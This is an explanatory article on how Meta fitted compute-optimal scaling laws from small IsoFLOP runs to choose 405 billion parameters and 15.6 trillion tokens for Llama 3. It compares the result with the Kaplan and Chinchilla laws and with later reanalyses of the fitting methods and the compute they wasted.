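# How Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of Llama 3 405B

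## The problem of splitting a fixed training budget

Llama 3 405B is a large language model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Meta had a fixed amount of computing to spend, so a larger model would have had to train on less text. To find a good split, Meta trained many small models, noted which sizes did best for the computing they used, and extrapolated to the large run. Researchers call the patterns behind this kind of extrapolation scaling laws. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes the procedure and a separate one for forecasting the finished model's score on a benchmark.

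### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, depending on how the tokenizer, a separate program, splits the text. Llama 3's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages 3.94 characters of English per token. Llama 2's averages 3.17, so it splits the same English text into about 24 percent more tokens. Token counts for models with different tokenizers are therefore only roughly comparable. The number of parameters is usually written as N and the number of training tokens as D. A passage that the model processes twice during training counts twice toward D, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

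Loss measures the model's quality, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not train on.

The cost of training is the total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations). This is a quantity of work and not a speed. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that the field still uses. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. That is the forward pass. Training then runs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change with each parameter and with each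 intermediate value in the network. This takes about twice the work, or 4 more operations per parameter. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token, and over a whole training run

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute budget. For Llama 3 405B this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs.

The formula leaves out some small terms, including the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones in its context, which grows with the length of the context. By Kaplan and colleagues' expression, this work would add about 4 percent to the forward pass of Llama 3 405B at its initial context length of 8,192 tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), reports a detailed count of the operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

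A budget of 6 × 10^23 FLOPs can train a model with 200 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The number of tokens per parameter (D divided by N) is 2.5 in the first case and 40 in the second. A model with too few parameters cannot fit all the patterns in the text, however much text it is trained on. A model with too many uses up the budget before it has processed enough text to make use of its size. The split with the lowest loss is somewhere between these extremes, and researchers call it compute-optimal.

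A company cannot find that point by arithmetic alone. It also cannot use trial and error at full scale because, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, it can usually train its largest model only once. It therefore has to estimate the point from smaller training runs.

### From larger models to more text

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the compute budget by a given factor always multiplies the best size by a fixed factor. In their fit, model size N grew as C^0.73 and the amount of training data D as C^0.27, where C is compute. (The exponents must add up to 1 because C is proportional to the product of N and D.) By this fit, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.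 With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times as large and the text only 6.5 times as long. They therefore recommended training very large models on modest amounts of data and stopping well before the loss levels off.

Developers followed the advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, also on 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

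Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question with more than 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split by three methods, including the one Meta later used, which compares models of different sizes trained with equal compute. They found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow about equally, so ten times the compute calls for a model roughly three times as large, trained on roughly three times as much text.

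Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law against the earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues. For a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, Kaplan's law recommends a model with 4.68 billion parameters, while Hoffmann's recommends 2.86 billion. They trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The other test was much larger. Hoffmann and colleagues used their methods to estimate that the best size for a model trained with Gopher's compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text. They report that Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla did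 better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, it averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher averaged 54.4 percent.

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than how they split the budget. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used about 17 percent more compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training), a slightly different tokenizer, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a side experiment on a model of 680 million parameters, the changes to the optimizer and the stored copy improved the loss by themselves. Some of Chinchilla's lead may therefore be due to these differences rather than the split. The comparison at 10^21 FLOPs is better controlled and supports the same conclusion.

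The well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the same work. One of the three methods gives 20.2 billion tokens for a compute-optimal model of 1 billion parameters, 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. The ratio stays nearly constant because N and D grow at nearly the same rate. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the compute budget determines the model size. The 6 × 10^23 FLOPs in the example above give about 71 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which matches Chinchilla almost exactly. The ratio of 20 is empirical, though, and may not hold for other data or training methods.

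### Why the two laws disagreed

The size of the disagreement was puzzling because both groups had trained the same kind of network to predict the next token. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so the learning rate was still high when they measured the loss early in a run. Those measurements overstated the loss that a short run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length.

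The explanation, though plausible, accounts for little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan and colleagues' setup and changed it step by step, using over 900 training runs on two web text datasets. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88 rather than the familiar 0.73, which includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text used for each update.

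| Setup | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's operations counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay fitted to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to model size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count of operations. The omission makes little difference in a large model, but in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained, it leaves out about 90 percent of the operations. Small models then appear smaller and seem to need less compute than they do, and the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does.

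Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, that was about as long as the whole run should have been, or longer, so they needed extra text just to get past it. This inflated the best token count at small budgets and made its growth at larger budgets look slow. The batch size caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per update, a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model closed most of the remaining gap, even with a constant learning rate. Fitting the learning rate decay to each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, changed the exponent by only about 0.03.

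Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, the table that converts each vocabulary token into numbers, out of their definition of model size. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) examined the effect of this choice, mainly through algebra. They rewrote the Chinchilla loss formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, without those parameters and simulated models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. Even with Chinchilla's formula, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had published.

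Both groups trace much of the gap to parts of the network that Kaplan and colleagues did not count, and both find that learning-rate decay matters little. They disagree about how much of the gap the counting explains. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, but they did not examine warmup, and they trained models of at most 4.6 million parameters. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute, so their longer list of causes is better supported. They also point out that all of these faults matter less as models grow. This is a problem when planning a large model from small ones, because an error in the small runs changes the slope of the line, and extrapolation magnifies it.

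### Meta's two questions

Meta had a fixed budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for training its largest Llama 3 model, almost 50 times what the largest Llama 2 model had taken and about 66 times Gopher's budget. At that scale, a poor split between model size and training data would waste a great deal of computing.

Meta chose a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. The main alternative, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token through only some of its blocks, so it can have many more parameters for the same computation per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives training stability as the reason for the dense design, but the choice also made the budget easier to plan. In a dense model, N is both the total number of parameters and the number used on each token, so C ≈ 6ND applies directly and, for a fixed C, choosing N also sets D. In a mixture-of-experts model the two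 parameter counts differ, and the developer has to choose both.

Meta meant only the flagship to be compute-optimal. It trained its smaller models on far more text than was compute-optimal, a practice known as overtraining. For example, it trained the model with 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Overtraining takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss, but it produces a small model that is cheap to run, which matters when many people will use it.

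Meta wanted to know how large the flagship model should be and how well it would score on benchmarks once trained. A scaling law that predicts loss is enough to choose the size. Because the training budget is fixed, each candidate size determines the number of training tokens, and the best size is the one with the lowest predicted loss.

Loss is averaged over every token in a body of general text, while a multiple-choice benchmark score depends only on whether the model ranks the correct answer first. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 5 to 25 percent while a wrong answer stays at 30 percent. Its loss on the correct answer drops substantially, but its score does not change. A further rise to 31 percent barely affects the loss but changes the model's answer from wrong to right. Predicting a score from a predicted loss therefore requires further evidence about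 how the two are related on that benchmark. Porian and colleagues note this limitation in their own work and in the two laws they compared, and add that most of the abilities benchmarks test do not appear at all in models as small as theirs. Meta therefore built a separate two-step forecast for benchmark scores and used the law for loss to choose the model's size.

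## How small training runs led to 405 billion parameters

Meta chose the size of its flagship model by fitting a new scaling law rather than using DeepMind's. It fitted the law to its own small training runs on the text it was preparing for Llama 3, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes.

### Comparing models at equal compute

Meta chose ten compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs. For each budget, it trained models of several sizes, within an overall range of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on as much text as the budget allowed. Meta then plotted each model's loss against its number of training tokens. The points for each budget form a U-shaped IsoFLOP curve, so called because all the models on it used equal compute. The largest models are on the left and the smallest on the right.

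These experiments used little compute compared with the flagship model. One run at each of the ten compute budgets adds up to 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 0.04 percent of what Meta planned to use for the flagship. Even ten runs at each budget would have used only about 0.4 percent.

In every run, the learning rate rose linearly over the first 2,000 updates, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Meta set the peak between 2 × 10^-4 and 4 × 10^-4, depending on model size. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, was 0.1 times the current learning rate. Runs with the same compute budget used the same batch size, which ranged from 250,000 to 4 million tokens across budgets.

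These settings avoid most of the trouble that Porian and colleagues found in Kaplan and colleagues' setup. Meta probably used its smallest batch with its smallest compute budget. If so, warmup took 0.5 billion tokens, or about 14 percent of the best run at that budget, which Meta's fitted law puts at about 3.6 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup of 1.6 billion tokens would have taken nearly half of that run. The run also got about 14,500 updates, while some of Kaplan and colleagues' best small runs got a few hundred. Warmup took only about 4 percent of Meta's largest runs, and this difference in share may have tilted the trend a little.

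### From parabolas to a power law

Meta tried only some of the possible sizes at each budget, so the best split usually lay between two that it had tested. To locate it, Meta fitted a parabola to the points on each curve and took the lowest point of the parabola as the optimum. This works because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. In the usual form of the method, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, describe it, the horizontal coordinate x is the logarithm of the model size or of the token count. The parabola is

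L = px² + qx + r,

where L is the loss, and its lowest point is at x = −q/(2p).

Suppose three models, each trained with 10^22 FLOPs, reach losses of 2.010, 2.000 and 2.006 after 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens. If x is the number of doublings from 200 billion tokens, the models are at x = −1, 0 and 1. The parabola through these points is 0.008x² − 0.002x + 2.000, which has its minimum at x = 0.125, or about 218 billion tokens. With the same compute, that corresponds to a model with 7.6 billion parameters, a size that none of the three models has. With more than three models, the parabola usually doesn't pass through every point, and fitting it averages out some of the noise in the individual runs.

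Ten curves gave Meta ten minima. Meta then assumed that the best number of tokens follows a power law,

D*(C) = k × C^b,

where D* is the compute-optimal number of tokens and k and b are constants. (Meta's paper writes A for k, α for b and, confusingly, N* for the number of tokens.) On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. Meta's fitted slope was 0.537, so ten times as much compute calls for about 3.4 times as much text and a model about 2.9 times as large. In a newsletter on new research, dblalock (2024) judged the line a good fit but saw a slight curve in the points, which would mean that very large budgets call for even more text per parameter.

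The ten budgets cover a factor of about 1,700 in compute, and the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs is 3,800 times the largest of them. Meta therefore had to extend the line over a wider range of compute than its experiments covered. This gave a recommended model size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

The extrapolation also assumes that a large run behaves like the small ones, but Meta trained the 405B model somewhat differently. The learning rate rose to a peak of 8 × 10^-5 over the first 8,000 updates, then fell to a hundredth of that. During the run, Meta increased the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens and changed the mixture of text, adding more mathematics, more text in languages other than English and more recent web pages. Nobody has measured how much these changes moved the best split between parameters and tokens at that scale.

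### What the published constants give

The text of Meta's paper gives the constants as b = 0.53 and k = 0.29. Putting them into the formula gives a very different model from the one Meta recommended. The first four rows of the table below, which are not Meta's figures, come from applying D = k × C^b to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs and then solving C = 6ND for the model size, N.

| Source of the numbers | b | k | Tokens | Parameters |
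|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants in the paper's text | 0.53 | 0.29 | 10.5 trillion | 605 billion |
| Longer exponent, same k | 0.537 | 0.29 | 15.8 trillion | 401 billion |
| Constants in the legend of Meta's plot | 0.537 | 0.299 | 16.3 trillion | 389 billion |
| Legend constants rounded to two places | 0.54 | 0.30 | 19.5 trillion | 325 billion |
| Meta's stated recommendation | | | 16.55 trillion | 402 billion |
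| The model Meta trained | | | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion |

The legend on Meta's plot of the fit gives both constants to three decimal places. In the text, Meta seems to have cut off the last digit of each constant instead of rounding it. Rounding would have come closer to the recommended token count, but would still have overshot it by about 3 trillion tokens. The legend's constants come close to the recommendation, and an exponent of 0.5373, which rounds to the legend's 0.537, gives 16.6 trillion. Czech and colleagues got an exponent of 0.5368 when they read the data points off Meta's published curves and repeated the fit.

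A third decimal place in b matters this much because the formula raises a very large number to the power b. Adding 0.001 to b increases the token count by about 6 percent, because (3.8 × 10^25)^0.001 is about 1.06. This sensitivity comes from how the formula is written and is a poor measure of how uncertain Meta's forecast was. Changing b while holding k fixed pivots the line around the point where C is 1 FLOP, about 19 powers of ten below the smallest experiment. If the runs had come out slightly differently, a new fit would have changed k as well, and the line would have pivoted around the middle of the data. A change of 0.001 in the slope would then have moved the forecast by only about 1.2 percent.

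Meta's recommended pair, 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, also exceeds the compute budget by about 5 percent, since 6 × 402 billion × 16.55 trillion is 3.99 × 10^25 FLOPs. At 16.55 trillion tokens, the budget allowed only 383 billion parameters. Meta does not explain how it got from the token count to the model size. The pair it actually trained, 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.79 × 10^25 FLOPs and matches the budget.

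Llama 3 405B processed about 6 percent less text than Meta's scaling law recommended, and dblalock calls it slightly undertrained by Meta's own results. The shortfall may be smaller, because the reported 15.6 trillion tokens may not include a later stage of about 800 billion tokens that taught the model to handle longer documents. Meta's overview of the training links the 15.6 trillion to the main stage, in which the model saw up to 8,192 tokens at a time. If Meta did not count the later stage, the total was 16.4 trillion, within 1 percent of the recommendation.

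### Why there was room to choose

Meta's IsoFLOP curves became flatter around the minimum as the compute budget grew. Meta concluded that small changes in the balance between model size and training tokens would hardly affect the flagship model's performance, and it says it chose 405 billion parameters on that basis.

The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla explains the flattening. It has the form

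L = E + P/N^0.34 + Q/D^0.28,

where E, P and Q are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of having limited text. Along one IsoFLOP curve, a model with twice the best number of parameters has half the best number of tokens, so the second term shrinks and the third grows. The net effect is a rise of about 2.3 percent in the two terms combined, whatever the budget. The terms themselves get smaller as compute grows. Between 10^22 FLOPs and Meta's budget they fall to about 28 percent of their earlier size, so the same mistake in the split raises the loss by only about 28 percent as much.

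Under this formula, a given mistake in model size wastes the same share of compute at any budget. The loss curve flattens as the budget grows, but lowering the loss by a given amount also takes more compute, and the two effects cancel exactly. A model with twice the best number of parameters wastes about 14 percent of its compute, and one that is 25 percent too large wastes about 1.5 percent. Czech and colleagues get a similar figure from Meta's own data, where a token count about 60 percent too high wastes 6.5 percent of the budget. Moderate mistakes waste little compute because the curve is shallow near its minimum at every scale, and the flattening that Meta saw adds little to this.

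By either measure, choosing 405 billion parameters instead of 402 billion was harmless. Even if the best size was 383 billion, a model with 405 billion would waste only about 0.1 percent of the compute.

The 402B and 405B figures may describe the same model. Meta published the dimensions of its flagship model, so its parameters can be counted. Each of the 126 layers has about 3.19 billion parameters, for a total of 401.6 billion. The embedding table and its counterpart at the output add about 4.2 billion, bringing the total to 405.8 billion. "402B" could be the count without these tables and "405B" the count with them. Meta does not say this in its paper, and the match may be a coincidence.

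At the flagship's width, each layer has 3.19 billion parameters, so Meta could adjust the model's size only in steps of that amount. The number of layers also had to suit the hardware. Meta divided the model into 16 consecutive stages and assigned each to different chips. It removed one layer from the first stage and one from the last, because those stages also had to handle the input and output tables. The final count of 126 is consistent with a plan for 128 layers, eight per stage, minus those two. A 128-layer model would have had about 412 billion parameters, a size the scaling law would have supported almost equally well.

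### Compute, ambition and memory

Meta's paper treats the compute budget as given and works out the model size from it. Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher, described the considerations behind the project more broadly in a July 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. Scialom led post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, while a separate team handled the pre-training that the scaling law was meant to plan. He was a well-placed colleague, but his account doesn't record how the pre-training team arrived at the model's size.

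Scialom called the decision to train such a large model "super simple" and said that Meta wanted the best model. The aim was to close the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4. He also pointed to the compute Meta had when the run began in January 2024, and said the next generation would be bigger because Meta was getting more chips. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and each carried out about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs takes about 67 days without interruptions. The compute budget therefore depended on how many chips Meta could use and for how long, so if Meta had started later with more chips, the same scaling law would have given a larger model size.

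Joe Spisak, who led product management for generative AI at Meta, gave another reason to build a large model. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, an interview recorded two days after the release, he said that Meta had planned all along to use the large model to teach smaller ones. Scialom likewise said that the large model helped Meta collect better training data for the smaller ones. Both reasons favor a large model but not a particular size.

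Scialom also gave a reason to keep the model smaller, which was the cost and difficulty of running it. Meta had to weigh the scaling laws, the available compute and the available text against what would fit on the hardware that people use. When the interviewer said that nobody could run a model this large at home, Scialom replied that it could run on a single node (one server) in the 8-bit number format FP8. He did not say that Meta chose 405 billion parameters for that reason. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) also mentions the single server, but presents the 8-bit version as a way to serve the finished model to many users.

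Fitting the model on one server does limit its size, however. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. In BF16, the 16-bit format that Meta otherwise used, each parameter takes two bytes, so 405 billion parameters need 810 gigabytes and two servers. Meta's 8-bit version uses one byte each for most of the parameters in the feedforward layers, which make up about four fifths of the model, and two bytes for each of the rest. That comes to roughly 490 gigabytes, leaving about 150 for the text being processed. By the same arithmetic, a model with 450 billion parameters would need about 540 gigabytes and still fit, but one with 605 billion would need about 730 gigabytes, which is more than the server has.

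## How the rule compares with Chinchilla and how far it can be trusted

DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given Meta a larger model trained on fewer tokens. For 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, it gives about 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens. Meta's law gives about 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, or roughly 40 tokens per parameter.

### Where the gap comes from

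Combining Meta's power law, D = k × C^b, with C = 6ND gives the number of tokens per parameter at any budget:

D/N = 6k² × C^(2b − 1).

The ratio stays constant only if b is exactly 0.5. Meta's b was 0.537, so the ratio grows as C^0.074. With k = 0.29, the formula gives these values:

| Compute budget (FLOPs) | Tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 (Meta's smallest experiments) | 3.5 billion | 0.28 billion | 12 |
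| 10^22 (Meta's largest experiments) | 189 billion | 8.8 billion | 21 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (the flagship) | 15.8 trillion | 401 billion | 39 |

At 10^22 FLOPs, Meta's law and DeepMind's rule almost coincide. They diverge as compute grows by a further factor of 3,800, which multiplies Meta's ratio of tokens to parameters by 1.84. If the ratio had stayed at 21 beyond 10^22 FLOPs, Meta would have arrived at about 544 billion parameters. If the exponent had been lower by 0.027 from that point on, at 0.51, the result would have been about 500 billion, roughly 100 billion more than Meta's law gives.

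Hoffmann and colleagues found the figure of 0.51 with the same IsoFLOP method. They repeatedly refitted random samples of their data, and the middle 80 percent of the results ran from 0.483 to 0.529. Meta's exponent is just outside that range. Hoffmann's team also noticed that extrapolating from their largest runs gave smaller optimal models than extrapolating from their smallest runs, which would make the best ratio of tokens to parameters rise at large budgets. This agrees with the slight curve that dblalock saw in Meta's points.

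### Checks on the Chinchilla figure

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods contradicted the ratio of 20. That method fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs at once, and the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the model size, compute and loss of 245 runs from a published plot, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. They traced the discrepancy to a setting in Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best constants.

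The early stop also explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.542 to 0.543 for the token exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a range this narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The new fit has a token exponent of 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.02, and implies roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The next table shows the results of each version for Meta's budget. The rows for Hoffmann and colleagues are scaled up from their published figures, and the row for Besiroglu and colleagues is calculated from their formula.

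| Law | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best points on training curves | 547 billion | 11.6 trillion | 21 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP curves | 496 billion | 12.8 trillion | 26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published loss formula | 290 billion | 22 trillion | 75 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected loss formula | 619 billion | 10.2 trillion | 17 |
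| Meta's law | 401 billion | 15.8 trillion | 39 |

Without the faulty fit, the Chinchilla data point to between 500 and 620 billion parameters. (The estimates of wasted compute in the previous section used the faulty formula, but the correction hardly affects them. A model twice the best size wastes about 16 percent of its compute instead of 14.)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports another possible weakness, which is that the model sizes Hoffmann and colleagues listed differ by up to 15.2 percent from the sizes that the models' dimensions imply. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with three different parameter counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. When they deliberately multiplied every size by the same number, the ratio changed but remained constant across compute budgets. Adding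 the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting them made it fall.

A counting error could therefore produce a rising ratio like Meta's. But the most likely error would be leaving the vocabulary tables out of the model sizes, which the 402B figure suggests Meta may have done, and leaving out parameters tends to make the ratio fall.

### Text and tokenizers

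The best ratio also depends on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP experiments on two other datasets and found token exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.47 for computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a wider spread, which Czech and colleagues list as 0.550 for an early version of its dataset, 0.476 for a later version and 0.422 for a public collection of web text. DeepSeek concluded that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for better text. DeepSeek's exponents vary by several times the difference between Meta's exponent and Chinchilla's, so the choice of text could explain that whole difference.

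It is hard to say whether it does. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports best ratios of only 10 to 12 on two filtered web datasets, with no clear trend as compute grew. Meta also filtered its text heavily, but its best ratio rose with compute. Meta has not released that text, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on it.

Adjusting for the tokenizer makes the gap larger. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stayed nearly constant across tokenizers that pack different amounts of text into each token. A model with longer tokens therefore needs fewer of them per parameter. Llama 3's tokens are about 24 percent longer than Llama 2's in English. If Chinchilla's tokens were about as long as Llama 2's, its 20 tokens per parameter correspond to about 16 of Llama 3's, compared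 with the 39 that Meta's law gives.

### A direct fit to Meta's runs

Czech and colleagues, who had repeated Meta's fit on the runs in its published plot, also fitted the Chinchilla loss formula to the same points:

L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β.

The IsoFLOP method uses each curve only to find its lowest point, while a direct fit uses every run to estimate all five constants together. Those constants then determine the best split of compute between model size and training text. At that split, with compute fixed, a slightly larger model lowers the second term by exactly as much as the reduction in text raises the third, so αP/N^α = βQ/D^β (this α is unrelated to the one in Meta's paper). Together with C = 6ND, this equation means that the best number of tokens grows as C^(α/(α + β)).

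Direct fits have a reputation for instability because a program searching for five constants can return a poor answer. Czech and colleagues reduced the search to two constants, α and β, and used linear regression to find the other three. In simulations where neither method had a built-in bias, the direct fit was also more precise, and the parabola method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's.

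On Meta's data, the parabola method gave about 60 percent more tokens at the flagship's compute budget than the direct fit. The direct fit puts the optimum at roughly 10 trillion tokens and 600 billion parameters, or about 17 tokens per parameter. Its α and β are nearly equal, so the token exponent is about 0.51. The ratio and the exponent are both close to those from the Chinchilla data.

Czech and colleagues describe two sources of error in fitting parabolas. The first is asymmetry. If α and β differ, one side of the loss curve is steeper than the other, but a parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point misses the true minimum. It misses by the same factor at every budget, which leaves the exponent b correct but makes k slightly wrong. In their noise-free simulation, which used the published Chinchilla formula and a realistic range of model sizes, the parabola method gave 3.92 trillion tokens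 at 10^24 FLOPs, while the true optimum was 4.04 trillion.

The second is off-centre sampling. Researchers choose which sizes to train before they know where the minimum is. If most of the models are on one side of it, the parabola fits that side too closely and its lowest point moves. In a simulation with every set of models centred on three times the best token count, the forecast was 2.6 percent too high. An offset that changes with the budget does more harm because it also tilts the fitted line, and extrapolation magnifies the error. Meta's published curves show signs of a changing offset.

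These two effects alone do not explain the result. When Czech and colleagues simulated Meta's experiment with a strongly drifting offset, the resulting error wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget, against 6.5 percent on the real data. They then filtered the real data by removing a few outliers and the runs far out on the longer side of a curve, and by dropping whole budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum. On the filtered data, the parabola method gave almost the same split as the direct fit to the unfiltered data. A few badly placed runs and nearly flat curves had apparently pulled Meta's line upward.

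The convergence is good evidence that Meta's 0.537 was too high, but weaker evidence that 600 billion was the right size. The same filtering on the Chinchilla data only reduced the disagreement between the methods, measured as wasted compute, from 37.9 to 12.5 percent. Czech and colleagues also assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that raises the sum of the second and third terms to a further power. On one collection of runs, this variant cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, although it barely helped at the farthest points. The best split still follows a power law under this variant, because the split that minimizes the sum also minimizes any positive power of it, but the fitted exponents could differ.

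Direct fits can also be ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four sets of runs, including the points from Meta's plot. For each set, they looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget in that set, less than a tenth as far as Meta extrapolated. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits, depending on the set.

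That ambiguity affects the predicted loss, but it probably affects the best split less. In a fit, larger values of both α and β can offset a higher E. This changes the loss forecast a great deal, but the token exponent depends only on the ratio of α to β. Mlodozeniec and Frei did not measure how much the split varied among their fits.

### What the error cost

If the direct fit is right, Meta's model had about two thirds of the optimal number of parameters. Czech and colleagues estimated that a run with the best split between parameters and training data would have reached the same loss with 6.5 percent less compute. They put the waste from the parabola method's error at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

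The $1.4 million figure looks too low. At the $2 per hour that Czech and colleagues assumed for an H100 chip, it buys 700,000 hours. Each chip would need to do about 980 trillion useful operations per second to complete 6.5 percent of Meta's compute budget in that time. They also assumed that chips reach half their peak speed, which implies a peak of about 1,960 trillion. The H100's peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion, and Nvidia's figure of nearly 2,000 trillion applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. Meta's chips ran at about 400 trillion. At that speed, the waste comes to about $3.4 million, with an interval of roughly $1 million to $7 million, out of about $53 million for the whole run. The 6.5 percent does not depend on chip speed.

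The corrected Chinchilla formula, which was fitted to different data, gives a similar best size of 619 billion parameters. Choosing 405 billion instead wastes about 6 percent of the compute and raises the loss by less than 0.001. Meta's remark that performance hardly depends on small changes in the split between model size and training tokens therefore holds even for a large change. A model with 600 billion parameters would have reached almost the same loss, so the success of Llama 3 405B is weak evidence that the scaling law was accurate.

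### Running costs and later models

The compute-optimal calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so Llama 3 405B needs about a third less compute per token than a model with 600 billion parameters. If the direct fit is right, this saving would equal the wasted training compute after six or seven trillion tokens of use.

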